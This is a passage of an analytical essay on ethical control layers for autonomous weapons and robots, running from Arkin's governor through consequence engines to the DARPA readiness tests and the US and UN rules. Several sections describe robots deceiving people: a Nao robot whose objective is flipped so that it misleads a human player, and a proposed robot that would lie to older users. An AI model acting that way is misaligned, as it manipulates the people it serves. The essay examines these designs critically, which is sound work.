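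Arkin replies by appealing to what he calls bounded morality, in which the robot only applies rules and the people who negotiated the treaties and wrote the orders supply the reasons for them. This is a good reply for prohibitions. A soldier who spares a hospital only because the rules require it has done nothing wrong, and armies train soldiers to follow such rules without first working out a theory of ethics.

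The reply is less convincing for obligations. Whoever wrote "Enemy convoys must be engaged" had reasons for attacking convoys in general, but nobody had reasons for attacking these three trucks. With Arkin's robot, nobody decides that these particular men should die. The robot's perception system classifies them, a general order covers their class, and the governor confirms that no rule protects them.

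Arkin could answer that landmines and artillery fired at a square on a map also kill without having reasons, and nobody expects them to have any. This exposes a weakness in the critics' argument, because they must treat the robot as enough of a decision-maker to need reasons while also holding that a machine can't have them.

A better version of the objection concerns the reasons of the people who use the weapon. An artillery officer chooses a particular square for a particular hour, usually because of something believed to be in it. Whoever sends out the robot approves attacks on anything of a certain kind that it meets in a zone during the mission. On this view, the objection is a matter of degree. It is weak against an order to destroy one known radar on a known hill, and strong against an order to attack any combatant in a province.

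Sparrow is cautious about the most sweeping moral claim against autonomous weapons, that they are evil in themselves. His *Robots and respect* finds the foundations of this claim weaker than critics have sometimes maintained, because it depends on an account of respect that is "essentially conventional". If convention determines what counts as respect for an enemy, as it does for the dead, that could differ between societies or change over time. Sparrow still thinks the case is strong enough to demand a ban on developing and using the weapons, and no improvement to the governor would answer that objection.

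Matthias's moral objection concerns disobedience. *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* argues that the governor metaphor leaves out conscience and dissent because it presents ethics as a feedback loop, which corrects deviations from a reference action much as Watt's device corrects an engine's speed. This misdescribes Arkin's program, which tests a proposed action before it happens and does not measure deviations or gradually correct them. Matthias also accuses Arkin of confusing laws, just war rules, rules of engagement and moral rules. He is right at least about the vocabulary, since the governor labels a lawful attack "unethical" if nobody ordered it. Part of this objection would disappear if Arkin had called the governor a compliance filter.

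The criticism about dissent would remain. In the interview, Matthias recalls people who saved lives by refusing orders in the Third Reich, and soldiers who refused to fire on their fellow citizens during the Arab Spring. He asks what would have happened if those governments had had robots that obeyed every order.

A robot with a governor can refuse some orders, as the funeral case showed, but only by applying a prohibition that somebody else has written and left active. Requiring two keys to change the laws of war in its memory stops one officer from deleting them, but does not protect against a government that holds both keys. Such a government could also remove the governor, which Arkin designed as a bolt-on component. It would then need far fewer people to cooperate in a massacre.

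Arkin's comparison with soldiers doesn't answer this, because it concerns how soldiers usually behave. In an army that mostly keeps to the law, robots that never take revenge might save many civilians, and losing an occasional refusal might do little harm. But when a government has turned on its own people, a soldier's refusal may be one of the few things still protecting them. Matthias is less persuasive when he compares soldiers' misconduct to shoplifting, which nobody would try to stop by having machines do all the shopping. Troops in the Iraq survey admitted to abuse, and a method of preventing it deserves more serious consideration than he gives it here.

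### Who answers for a wrongful strike

Sparrow's objection about responsibility applies after the robot has killed the wrong person. As Marchant and colleagues summarise it, he considers holding the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine responsible for a war crime, and finds serious difficulties with each. They also report Asaro's doubt that anyone could meaningfully punish a robot, since it is unlikely to be a moral agent and ideas such as deterrence and rehabilitation do not seem to apply to it.

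Matthias suggests that an unforeseeable action by a machine that learns may be like the collapse of a house in an earthquake. If the builders followed the regulations, nobody is to blame. He thinks the law can handle financial liability with a fiction, by treating a self-driving car as responsible for the damage it causes and requiring it to be insured, much as the law already treats a company as liable. But he knows of no comparable fiction for moral guilt. He is more optimistic than Asaro about prevention, because reprogramming a machine can reliably stop a particular fault from recurring, while five years in prison may not reform a criminal.

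Arkin and colleagues try to close the gap before the mission by having named people accept responsibility. That can settle who must explain a bad strike, and perhaps who must pay compensation. It is much less able to settle guilt, because war crimes generally require intent and knowledge. An operator who typed their name in the morning did not know that the robot would mislabel a farmer at noon and kill him, let alone intend it.

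This gap is less peculiar to robots than Sparrow's argument suggests, because a soldier who kills a civilian through an honest and reasonable mistake is not normally guilty of a war crime either. Carelessness is harder to deal with, because investigators can examine whether a soldier took enough care before firing, but with a robot they would have to examine the people who tested its perception, wrote its obligations and set its certainty threshold. They could start, for example, with a commander who lowered the threshold for "combatant" from 95% to 70% to get more attacks approved.

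Marchant and colleagues take no position on whether Sparrow is right, though Arkin, one of the paper's eleven authors, had argued against him two years earlier.

A robot that generated its own attacks would do worse on both reasons and responsibility than one with Arkin's governor. It would make more of the decision itself, so people would supply reasons for less of it, and investigators might have no list of obligations to help them work out why it chose a target. Arkin's governor at least records which rules allowed the strike and who accepted them.

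## From 2013: designs that choose actions as well as block them

The cameras on an armed patrol boat might detect a person in the water, 200 metres to one side of its planned route. If the controller proposes staying on course, Arkin's governor allows it because that response is nonlethal, and the boat leaves the person to drown without breaking a rule.

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, argue that an ethical layer should veto actions and also come up with new ones when doing nothing would let somebody come to harm. They borrow this from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose first law of robotics forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction. Arkin's governor addresses part of the ban on injuring people. From 2013 onwards, several groups worked on designs in which a component,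 or a person, also supplies the action that prevents harm.

### The consequence engine

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, started with a design close to a governor. Robohub's *Ethical robots some technical and ethical challenges* describes a robot that would simulate every action it could take next, rule out the unsafe ones and leave its ordinary controller to choose from the rest. Winfield then argued that it was "surprisingly easy" to go further. A simulation that includes other people can also find the action that harms them least. He calls the component that runs the simulation a consequence engine.

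Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, explain it with a robot and a woman who are both heading for a hole in the ground. The engine simulates four actions and scores the danger of each from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
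| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the woman would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot takes whichever action is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous for her, which here means going right and bumping into her before she reaches the hole.

The last row shows how this design differs from Arkin's. In his notation, standing still is ∅, the null response, which is always permissible. Winfield's engine scores standing still like any other action, and here gives it as bad a score as driving straight on.

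The engine will also cause slight harm to prevent worse harm, so its prediction of what would otherwise happen has to be right. If the scores are treated as amounts of harm, and the woman has a probability p of falling in, her expected harm is 10p if the robot stands still and 4 if it bumps into her, so bumping into her reduces the expected harm only if p is above 0.4. But the engine assumes that she will keep going in a straight line instead of estimating p, so it would also bump into a woman who had seen the hole and was about to stop.

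### Rescuing one robot, or neither

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots. One had the engine, and others stood in for humans. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software, and the stand-ins could not detect it. But they turned away from anything close to them, so the ethical robot could keep one out of the hole by getting in its way.

The designers set the candidate actions by laying a grid of 30 points over the area around the hole and the robot's goal. Every half second, the engine ran a ten-second simulation of moving to each point, and the robot took the action with the best score. A tracking system supplied everyone's position and the software supplied the hole's, so the experiment, like Arkin's prototype, assumed that the robot's perception worked.

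On its own, the robot avoided the hole every time. With one stand-in heading for the hole, it made the rescue in every run, though the paper doesn't give the number of runs. The researchers then sent two stand-ins towards the hole at once. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gives the results of the 33 runs:

| Stand-ins rescued | Runs |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 |
| One | 16 |
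| Neither | 14 |

The robot rescued at least one stand-in in about 58% of the runs. In the other 14 runs it had time to save one, but it set off towards one stand-in, changed course when it detected the danger to the other, and reached neither in time. Many of the successes were luck, because small differences in starting position or timing made one danger show up before the other.

The team had deliberately given the robot no rule for choosing between the stand-ins, partly because they thought ethicists should write such a rule. That is a respectable reason, but almost any rule that made the robot finish one rescue before starting another, even a coin toss, would probably have saved more of them.

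A governor cannot get into this difficulty, because it can withhold fire from two groups of people as easily as from one. But a robot can be in only one place at a time, so rescuing one person can prevent it from rescuing another. Any design that makes a robot responsible for preventing harm therefore also needs a way to decide whom to help when it can't help everyone.

### Adding a planner

In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) moved the idea to Nao robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall. They agree with Arkin that a separate layer should govern the controller, but their layer can select an action as well as inhibit one. The controller proposes up to five places to go: two fixed locations, one of them dangerous, and three points on the path that the human's stand-in seems to be taking. The ethical layer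 simulates and scores these options about once a second. It enforces the best one only if its score is clearly higher than the next best, which reduces needless switching between options.

In four experiments, with five runs of each, the robot kept itself out of danger, walked into danger when ordered to, and blocked the stand-in's path to the dangerous place. It also delayed obeying an order to go elsewhere until it had made the rescue.

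For this to work, the ordinary controller has to propose the rescue, and a controller built for deliveries or patrols is unlikely to do that. Bremner and colleagues therefore put a planner inside the ethical layer. The controller proposes its usual tasks, and the layer simulates them. If all of them leave the human too close to danger, the planner adds three points where the robot could intercept the human. A decision module then compares all the options, putting human safety first, obedience second and the robot's safety third.

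They tried this on two Naos in five experiments and describe one representative run of each. In the rescue experiments, the robot intercepted the human's stand-in even when it had orders to go to the dangerous place itself. The planner worked because its designers knew what sort of emergency to expect, and they acknowledge that its method would not generalise well.

They also used a model checker, a program that explores every combination of inputs a system might receive, to prove that the decision module follows its rules. With two options to compare, each proof took under a minute and covered 1,192 states. With three, the team gave up after a week and succeeded only after adding assumptions, such as that if A is safer than B and B is safer than C, then A is safer than C. Each proof then took between 64 and 77 hours and covered about 1.7 million states. The team considers three options enough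 because the planner adds three, but in the rescue experiments the module chose among five.

An earlier attempt, *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015), simplified the e-puck arena to a grid of 25 squares. Bremner and colleagues report that a model based on this grid gave very different probabilities from the real experiments. Their own proof avoids that problem by covering only the module's choice of action. If the simulation wrongly predicts that the human is safe, the module can follow its rules and still let the human walk into danger.

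### One changed line

A robot that can work out how to help somebody can also work out how to harm them. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), Vanderelst and Winfield demonstrated this with a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. One Nao robot played the human and walked to one of two buttons on the floor. A second Nao knew which button won. It could do nothing, walk to either button, or point at either one, and it assumed the human would go wherever it pointed.

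For each action, the robot predicted where both players would end up and scored the result for each:

q = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(d − 0.25)</sup>)

Here d is the player's final distance from the losing button, in metres. A player standing on the losing button scores about 0.08, and one standing a metre away scores more than 0.99. One line of code then determines which score the robot tries to maximise:

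- Ethical: q<sub>human</sub>
- Competitive: q<sub>robot</sub>
- Aggressive: −q<sub>human</sub>

When the human headed for the losing button, the ethical robot waved its arms and pointed to the winning one. The competitive robot walked to the winning button itself, whatever the human was doing. The aggressive robot waited until the human was about to win and then pointed to the losing button, although it gained nothing by doing so.

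This is mathematically unsurprising, since adding a minus sign turns any program that maximises something into one that minimises it. To mislead the human, the aggressive robot needed a prediction of where the human was going, a measure of what the human wanted and an assumption that the human would trust it. More worryingly, the ethical robot already had all three, because it needed them to help. Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots check their ethical rules with a secure server, but thought this would not stop a determined designer. They concluded that preventing misuse needs legislation.

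### Is a part that can only block safer to get wrong?

A similar change to Arkin's governor would also be deadly. If a programmer reversed its final decision, it would approve the attack on the funeral and block the one on the convoy. But it could still approve only attacks that the controller had proposed. However it fails, a component that can only block cannot add to the attacks the robot would have carried out without it. The aggressive Nao's ethical layer had no such limit. The robot started each trial with no goal of its own, and it misled the human because its ethical layer proposed that action.

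The guarantee is limited because it only compares the robot with its own controller. The controller in Arkin's prototype proposed attacking every enemy it identified, so a robot that is no worse than its controller could still be very bad. The guarantee also holds only if people would use the robot in the same way without a governor. A commander who trusts the governor may draw a larger kill zone or send the robot closer to a town, and a faulty governor could then lead to more deaths than having none.

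Arkin's prototype also chooses actions as well as blocking them. It searches for the release point with the least carnage, and changing "least" to "most" would reverse its behavior, much as the minus sign reversed the Nao's. For a target with a necessity rating of 5, where the table sets no limit on collateral damage, it would then pick the most destructive release point that broke no prohibition.

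On a weapon, errors in a check that can only block fire are still less dangerous than errors in one that also chooses actions, provided that holding fire is fairly safe. It isn't when the robot is protecting soldiers, and the condition doesn't apply to the patrol boat, where the danger comes from continuing what it is doing.

### A governor that interrupts people

Arkin's own laboratory later built a governor that starts actions. *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Shim and Arkin, 2015) describes a design for people with early Parkinson's disease. The disease can leave the face with little expression, so caregivers may misread what a patient feels and treat the patient worse. A robot sits in on sessions between patient and caregiver and intervenes when it detects a threat to someone's dignity.

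The new governor keeps the blackboard of true-or-false statements, but it uses six if-then rules to choose actions instead of checking actions proposed by a controller. The rules apply when the patient shouts, swears, interrupts, stays silent too long or leaves the seat, or when either person is in danger. Each rule leads to a set of stock responses, and the robot picks a phrase and a gesture from the set at random. For an angry patient, it might turn its head and say "Let's calm down now." The robot is designed to avoid repeating a response that doesn't work.

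Shim and Arkin still call the rules prohibitions and obligations, but these now apply to the patient instead of the robot. The patient has an "obligation" to stay until the session ends. Only the safety rule covers the caregiver, who could shout at the patient without triggering any other rule. That is an odd gap in a system meant to protect patients' dignity. Parkinson's disease often makes people speak more quietly, so a symptom could trigger the rule about silence.

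An expert in occupational therapy reviewed the rules and asked that safety come before everything else and that the robot's responses not blame patients. Shim writes in *Intervening Ethical Governor* that, for a later user study, the team filmed a humanoid robot intervening in staged sessions, showed the videos to people aged 60 or over and interviewed them about whether its responses were appropriate. Shim says the interviews produced suggestions for improving the rules, but gives no figures. The careers site Ladders printed one reaction to the idea: if the robot "told me to 'please calm down,' I'd smack him".

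Watching a robot interrupt someone else's argument is a weak test of how it would feel to be interrupted. The study can show whether the interventions look reasonable, but not whether they protect anyone's dignity. The remark in Ladders also points to a risk that a weapon's governor doesn't have. When that governor wrongly blocks an attack, the robot does nothing, but a robot that wrongly tells a sick person to calm down causes the kind of harm it was meant to prevent.

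Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019), in *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI*, planned a robot with even more discretion. It would derive an action from each of three ethical theories, and an arbiter would choose between them according to the situation and the emotions of those involved. The robot might lose a game to a child on purpose, or deceive an older person to make sorting pills less frustrating. In 2007, Arkin had wanted robots to apply rules that people had already settled, but this robot would decide which ethical theory to follow and whether a lie was acceptable.

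The 2019 paper is a plan and reports no results. In *From HHI to HRI*, Borenstein, Melo Cruz and colleagues (2023) were still asking which parts of human ethical decision-making a robot should use.

### Missions that people approve

Don Brutzman and colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School in California leave it to people to propose actions. From 2013, they argued that a robot boat or submarine does not need to reason about ethics if its orders already contain the ethical limits, in a form that both a commander and the vehicle can follow.

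They write a mission as a chart of goals, such as "search area A". Each goal ends in success, failure or the breach of a constraint, and each outcome leads to another goal or ends the mission. The constraints might specify where the vehicle may go, or whose permission it needs before using a weapon. A commander reads the whole chart and approves it, and the vehicle checks the constraints during the mission.

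An obligation in Arkin's governor only permits an attack that the controller has proposed. An approved goal in the naval design has more force, because the vehicle sets out to achieve it. One of the group's example missions is a search for a sailor who has fallen overboard.

Such a mission is also small enough for people to check every possible sequence before launch. Five goals in a fixed order, with three possible endings each, produce at most 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 sequences. The group has mostly used simulations to show that vehicles carry out these missions as written, which is useful evidence about the software but not about whether the planners thought of everything.

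### Moral reasoning in every part of the robot

Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University who collaborated on the Parkinson's project, doubts that designers can confine ethics to one component. He argues that any ordinary decision can turn into a moral one, so they should build moral reasoning deep into a robot's architecture. That reasoning would also cover nonlethal actions that Arkin's governor never checks, such as the roadblock that puts a bus in danger.

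Scheutz and Gordon Briggs demonstrated part of the idea with a small humanoid robot that can reject orders. A person proposes an action by giving a command. While working out how to respond, the robot checks whether it knows how to perform the action, whether it is able to, whether the speaker has the authority to ask and whether the action is permissible. When told to walk off the edge of a table, the robot refused and said that this was unsafe, but it complied after the person promised to catch it.

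The system in the demonstration changes its answer because of what somebody says, which Arkin's governor can't do. But this is still a case of blocking. The demonstration doesn't show a robot noticing an emergency by itself and deciding to help.

### The person in the water

None of these groups tested their design on the patrol boat's problem, but the way each one works suggests what it would do.

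| Design | Source of a rescue | Gain over the governor | New judgment it must get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence engine | A list of actions, or an added planner | Treats carrying on as a choice with consequences | What will happen to the person, and how much harm to risk in helping |
| Intervening governor | A stock response attached to a rule | Acts without waiting for a proposal | When to interfere |
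| Approved mission | The people who planned it | A commander has agreed to the rescue beforehand | Which emergencies to plan for |
| Moral reasoning throughout | Potentially any part of the robot | Can respond to an emergency during any task | Which moral rules matter in each component |

A consequence engine would turn the boat around only if its simulation predicted that the person would drown and its list of actions included one that would help. The robot in the e-puck trials could only move to a different place, which wouldn't save a drowning person, so the designers would have to add an action such as dropping a life raft. An intervening governor could call for help as soon as a rule about people in the water applied, but its stock response might be wrong for a diver. The approved mission would work very well if the planners had included a branch for this situation, but otherwise the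 boat would carry on. Scheutz's approach has the best chance of coping with an emergency that nobody had listed, but it is the hardest to test because it has no single component to check.

Designs that look for emergencies also have far more chances to be wrong. Arkin's governor runs only when the controller proposes a lethal action, which may happen a few times in a mission. Winfield's engine ran twice a second, or 7,200 times an hour. If it raised a false alarm once in 10,000 cycles, and the errors were independent, it would have about an even chance of causing at least one needless rescue each hour. Real errors come in clusters, since a buoy that looks like a head will keep looking like one, but the boat would still spend part of its time on needless rescues.

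That may be acceptable for a life raft, but not for a lethal action. If a man with a rifle stood on the quay, apparently about to fire into a crowd, and the boat's controller again proposed nothing, an engine that counts inaction as harm could decide to shoot him. It would need to identify him correctly, which is already the weakest part of Arkin's design, and predict what he was about to do. If he were a policeman, or about to put the rifle down, the engine would have killed someone whom no controller or commander had proposed to attack.

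A designer could leave the boat free to start a rescue but still require a proposal from the controller, an obligation in its orders and the governor's approval for every use of its weapons. The rescue would need a separate check, because an armed boat that turns sharply towards a swimmer could run down a dinghy on the way, and Arkin's governor would not block that manoeuvre.

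## 2024 to 2026: testing the whole weapon system before use

The consequence engine and the later governors all work during the robot's mission. In January 2024 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, asked for ways to judge an autonomous weapon before deployment. The call for proposals was titled *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024).

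The programme's summary page, DARPA's *ASIMOV*, sets out two measures, the ethical difficulty of a particular use of a weapon and a system's readiness for that use. Separating them makes sense because a weapon that can be trusted to destroy a radar on an empty island may be unfit to attack a convoy in a town. Arkin's prototype would run the same four tests in both places, and none of them checks whether its perception is good enough for the town.

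In December 2024, DARPA announced that it had awarded seven contracts, each for a different approach (DARPA, 2024). One, worth $8 million, went to COVAR, a Virginia company. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military takes on question of when AI is the right thing* reports that the programme aims to create an "ethical autonomy language", which testers would use to evaluate how difficult specific situations are. Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* compares the hoped-for benchmarks to technology readiness levels, the scale engineers use to rate a technology's maturity.

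Arkin took up the problem too, with his former co-author Alan Wagner and two engineers from Lockheed Martin, Leete Skinner and Mark Hoffman. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, they adopt ASIMOV's aim and acknowledge a DARPA contract. The paper is undated, but its newest dated reference is from May 2024, and the contract number appears to include the fiscal year 2025, which began in October 2024, so they probably wrote it that autumn or later.

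The paper describes a method but reports no results, including scores for any real or simulated weapon. It labels its example of the central diagram "under development". According to Keller, ASIMOV lasts 24 months, so work that began in late 2024 would finish around the end of 2026.

### A readiness level and the argument behind it

The diagram is an "ethics knowledge graph". Its top claim is that the weapon acts ethically. Nobody can test that directly, so Arkin and colleagues split it into five claims, one for each of the US military's principles for AI: that the system is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They keep splitting until they reach claims that an observation can support. For instance, a branch under "reliable" might end in the claim that the aircraft recognises army trucks in rain, supported by results from simulated flights in rain.

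Safety engineers call this kind of structured argument an assurance case. It makes gaps easier to find because readers can see which claims have no evidence beneath them. But somebody still has to judge whether the smaller claims together support the larger one. If nobody includes a claim about recognising surrender, every claim in the graph can have good evidence and the weapon can still shoot people holding up white flags.

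The method then gives the weapon an autonomous readiness level for each of the five principles. The level consists of a number for legal compliance and, optionally, letters for conduct better than the law requires. The paper explains the scale using the principle of responsibility:

| Part of the level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The proposed use is illegal |
| 1 | The system meets the legal minimum, as a military lawyer defines it |
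| 2 and above | Increasing percentage improvements on that minimum |
| A | Double intention |
| B | Honour |
| C | "Jus ad Bellum assurance" |
| D | Reasoning about context, to help soldiers with difficult choices |

A system might therefore earn a 2A for responsibility. The paper doesn't specify what the percentages measure, so the meaning of the 2 is unclear. For example, a strike that kills nobody in the taxi is better than a lawful strike that kills two people, but it isn't obviously more lawful by some percentage.

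The letter C is also puzzling. *Jus ad bellum* is the law on when a state may go to war, and a drone's designers can hardly ensure that a state follows it. Elsewhere the paper discusses the aftermath of war, when lawful killings may have turned survivors into new enemies, and C may have been meant to refer to that.

The letter A marks a larger change from Arkin's earlier work. Under his 2007 requirement E, the encoded rules had to secure double intention, so a robot without it failed the specification. Arkin and colleagues now treat the duty to reduce civilian harm as much as possible as an addition to the legal requirement, and they award an optional letter for it. A weapon rated 1 with no letter could still be legally ready for use. That may be an accurate reading of the law, but it is a weaker requirement than the one Arkin set in 2007.

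### Many versions of one mission

The evidence comes from simulation. Testers describe a mission in general terms, listing its key events and the things that can vary, and a program generates many versions of it. Three scores then feed into the readiness level:

- **Ethical difficulty** belongs to the mission. Testers work it out before any simulated flight.
- **Ethical capability** belongs to the weapon. Testers also work this out beforehand, from records such as its design and earlier test results.
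- **Ethical activity** is what the weapon does in the simulation, so it can differ from one version to the next.

The example mission reuses the 2009 convoy scenario, with the hospital, apartment building and taxi in the same places. In 2009, the team used the scenario to test whether the governor could choose an acceptable strike. In the newer work, the simulator also shows what happens inside the weapon, through connections that Arkin and colleagues call "test ports". These provide observations of target sensing, context reasoning and engagement reasoning.

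The governor relied on target sensing that it could not check. Suppose one version of the mission replaces the army convoy with three civilian trucks, and the perception system labels them as an enemy convoy. The controller and the governor both use that label, but the tester knows it is wrong because the tester's own software put civilian trucks on the road. Testers could also measure what proportion of errors the controller and the governor share.

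The test ports also help testers see whether an aircraft held fire for the right reason. It might spare the civilian trucks because it identified them correctly, or because it misidentified a warehouse as a mosque and applied the rule about cultural property. Both flights end without an attack, but only the first is a reason to trust the aircraft on another road.

Whether the tests catch mislabelled civilians depends on which versions of the example the testers generate, and the paper doesn't list them. The example begins after the aircraft has "encountered and discriminated" an enemy convoy, so the hardest step, identifying the target, is assumed to have gone well, as in 2009. Moving the taxi or changing the weather around a genuine convoy would thoroughly test the choice of weapon but would barely test the choice of target.

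Even a good set of versions can miss rare mistakes. If a weapon attacked unlawfully in 0.3% of cases, it would have about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 independent simulated missions without an unlawful attack (0.997<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.05). At that rate, 10,000 real attacks would include about 30 unlawful ones. This calculation assumes that the simulated missions resemble the real ones.

The paper specifies only that the level is a function of the three scores, but how they combine also matters. If the function were an average, excellent design documents could make up for bad behaviour in the simulator. A safer rule would let bad behaviour lower the level but never let design documents raise it.

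A readiness level also applies only to a particular use. Testers might approve an aircraft to engage convoys, and a commander might then order it to engage any combatant in the zone. That mission is different and harder, and the old level is no evidence that the aircraft is ready for it. Unless somebody enforces this limit when the orders change, people will treat the level as approval for any use.

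Testing a weapon system before use doesn't make a governor redundant. Testers can discover months in advance that the perception system confuses farm trucks with army trucks, but they cannot know that a convoy will stop beside a clinic on a particular day. The governor can then withhold fire if someone has marked the clinic on the map.

Who does the testing also matters. Matthias wanted independent third parties to build the moral components of a robot. Lockheed Martin employs two of the four authors and makes the Hellfire missile that the simulated aircraft carried in 2009. Its engineers' knowledge of weapons is useful for designing a test, but for the same reason, somebody else should decide which versions of the mission count.

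### What the United States requires

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The 2023 version was still the latest when the Congressional Research Service (2026) described it in March.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the Pentagon's 2023 text within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline for the update was 3 September. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described it as pending in late July, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published it since, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

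That text requires weapons with autonomous functions to undergo hardware and software verification before use, along with realistic trials that account for an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must also approve most fully autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if the military need is urgent.

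The directive also requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Nobody has to approve each shot. An operator who judged beforehand that a zone contained only enemy vehicles might satisfy the rule. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, notes that the people who authorise or operate these weapons must also take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

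The directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator before continuing. Arkin's test for whether a target lies inside the kill zone would be one way to meet part of this requirement, but the clause does not require a test for whether the target is an enemy. The directive also does not require an ethical governor, or any other component that checks each proposed attack against the laws of war.

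The policy also does not ban any type of weapon. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision lengthened the policy from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles and a flowchart of go/no-go decisions, but imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

### What the United Nations talks produced

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, its group of experts agreed on elements for a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons.

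They describe such a weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Arkin's aircraft would fit this description. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), also stated that a weapon still counts as one if a person sets the parameters of its targets beforehand. An obligation in the governor sets such parameters.

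That December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for testing that included realistic simulations. It also proposed limits on the duration and area of an operation and on the number of attacks a weapon could make by itself. The limit on attacks would partly make up for the governor's lack of a running total, since a cap of three would stop the aircraft after its third strike. This limit is crude, but applying it doesn't require deciding how much civilian harm destroying a convoy would justify.

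By July 2026, the draft had stricter provisions on testing. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross praised the provisions for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments" and for making the identification, selection and engagement functions, which include the targeting judgment, adequately predictable and reliable.

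Some of the July text was later removed. According to an automatic transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate complained of deleted paragraphs and last-minute changes. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* ("Will AI weapons with a lower bar for 'human control' become a disaster?"), a 2026 article in the Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21, also reports that wording on human control was removed.

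The group's chair told the same meeting that the agreed elements still require control and human judgment, along with measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. States disagree about how much these elements require. In another UN transcript, Turkey accepts the text on the understanding that it creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct human control. Neither the December draft nor the chair's summary mentions anything like a governor. The closest measure in the draft is a way to deactivate the weapon in time.

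The Red Cross also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Under these rules, the 2009 aircraft could have attacked tanks but not soldiers gathered at a funeral or anywhere else. The rules would remove the cases in which the targeting judgment is hardest, such as the farmer, the wedding guests and the man trying to surrender. That would probably protect more people than a better governor could, but it would also rule out attacks on soldiers that the law allows.

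Testing a whole weapon also requires agreement on what belongs to it. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, Aurel Sari imagines a network in which one sensor finds a target, a separate program analyses the data and a weapon elsewhere fires. The components doing each job may change from one attack to the next. Sari argues that the agreed wording could cover anything capable of contributing, and that states might then have to review software that nobody built as a weapon. This matters for testing because, if a program on a distant server applies the label "combatant", a test of the aircraft alone leaves out the component most likely to get somebody wrongly killed.

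None of this is binding yet. Seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, but the review conference, which decides by consensus and ended on 21 November, agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, Associated Press via ABC News, 2026).

### When a person holds the veto

Both the American directive and the UN text strongly emphasize human judgment. Armies already use software that proposes targets for a person to approve. Much like the governor, that person can refuse a proposal but often depends on the same software for information about the target.

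In *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman, Clingo and Wagner tested how well people resist bad advice. Wagner, a roboticist, also worked on the governor's companion components and the readiness levels. Volunteers briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, then had to identify one from memory and decide whether to fire on it. A robot then gave random advice, and the volunteers could change their minds. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their decision in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

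The volunteers were not trained operators and the task was deliberately hard, so the figures probably don't carry over to a military headquarters. Still, the volunteers set aside their own information when the machine disagreed, so independent evidence helps only if the reviewer is willing to rely on it over the machine.

The best-known account from a real war is Yuval Abraham's April 2024 report in +972 Magazine, which said Israeli officers had used a program called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. His anonymous sources said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the program was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military disputed the account and said its analysts had to verify each target independently.

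If the sources are right, the check could catch a woman the program had marked by mistake, but not a civilian man. It was independent of the program but still almost useless, because it tested whether the target was male, and most of the people marked by mistake were men, like those marked correctly.

The December 2025 UN draft asked states to reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, "as much as possible". Armies could measure this bias the way ASIMOV's contractors hope to measure weapons. During an exercise, testers could include known civilians among the nominated targets and count how many the reviewers reject. Reviewers should get the same time per target as they would in a war, for example 20 seconds.
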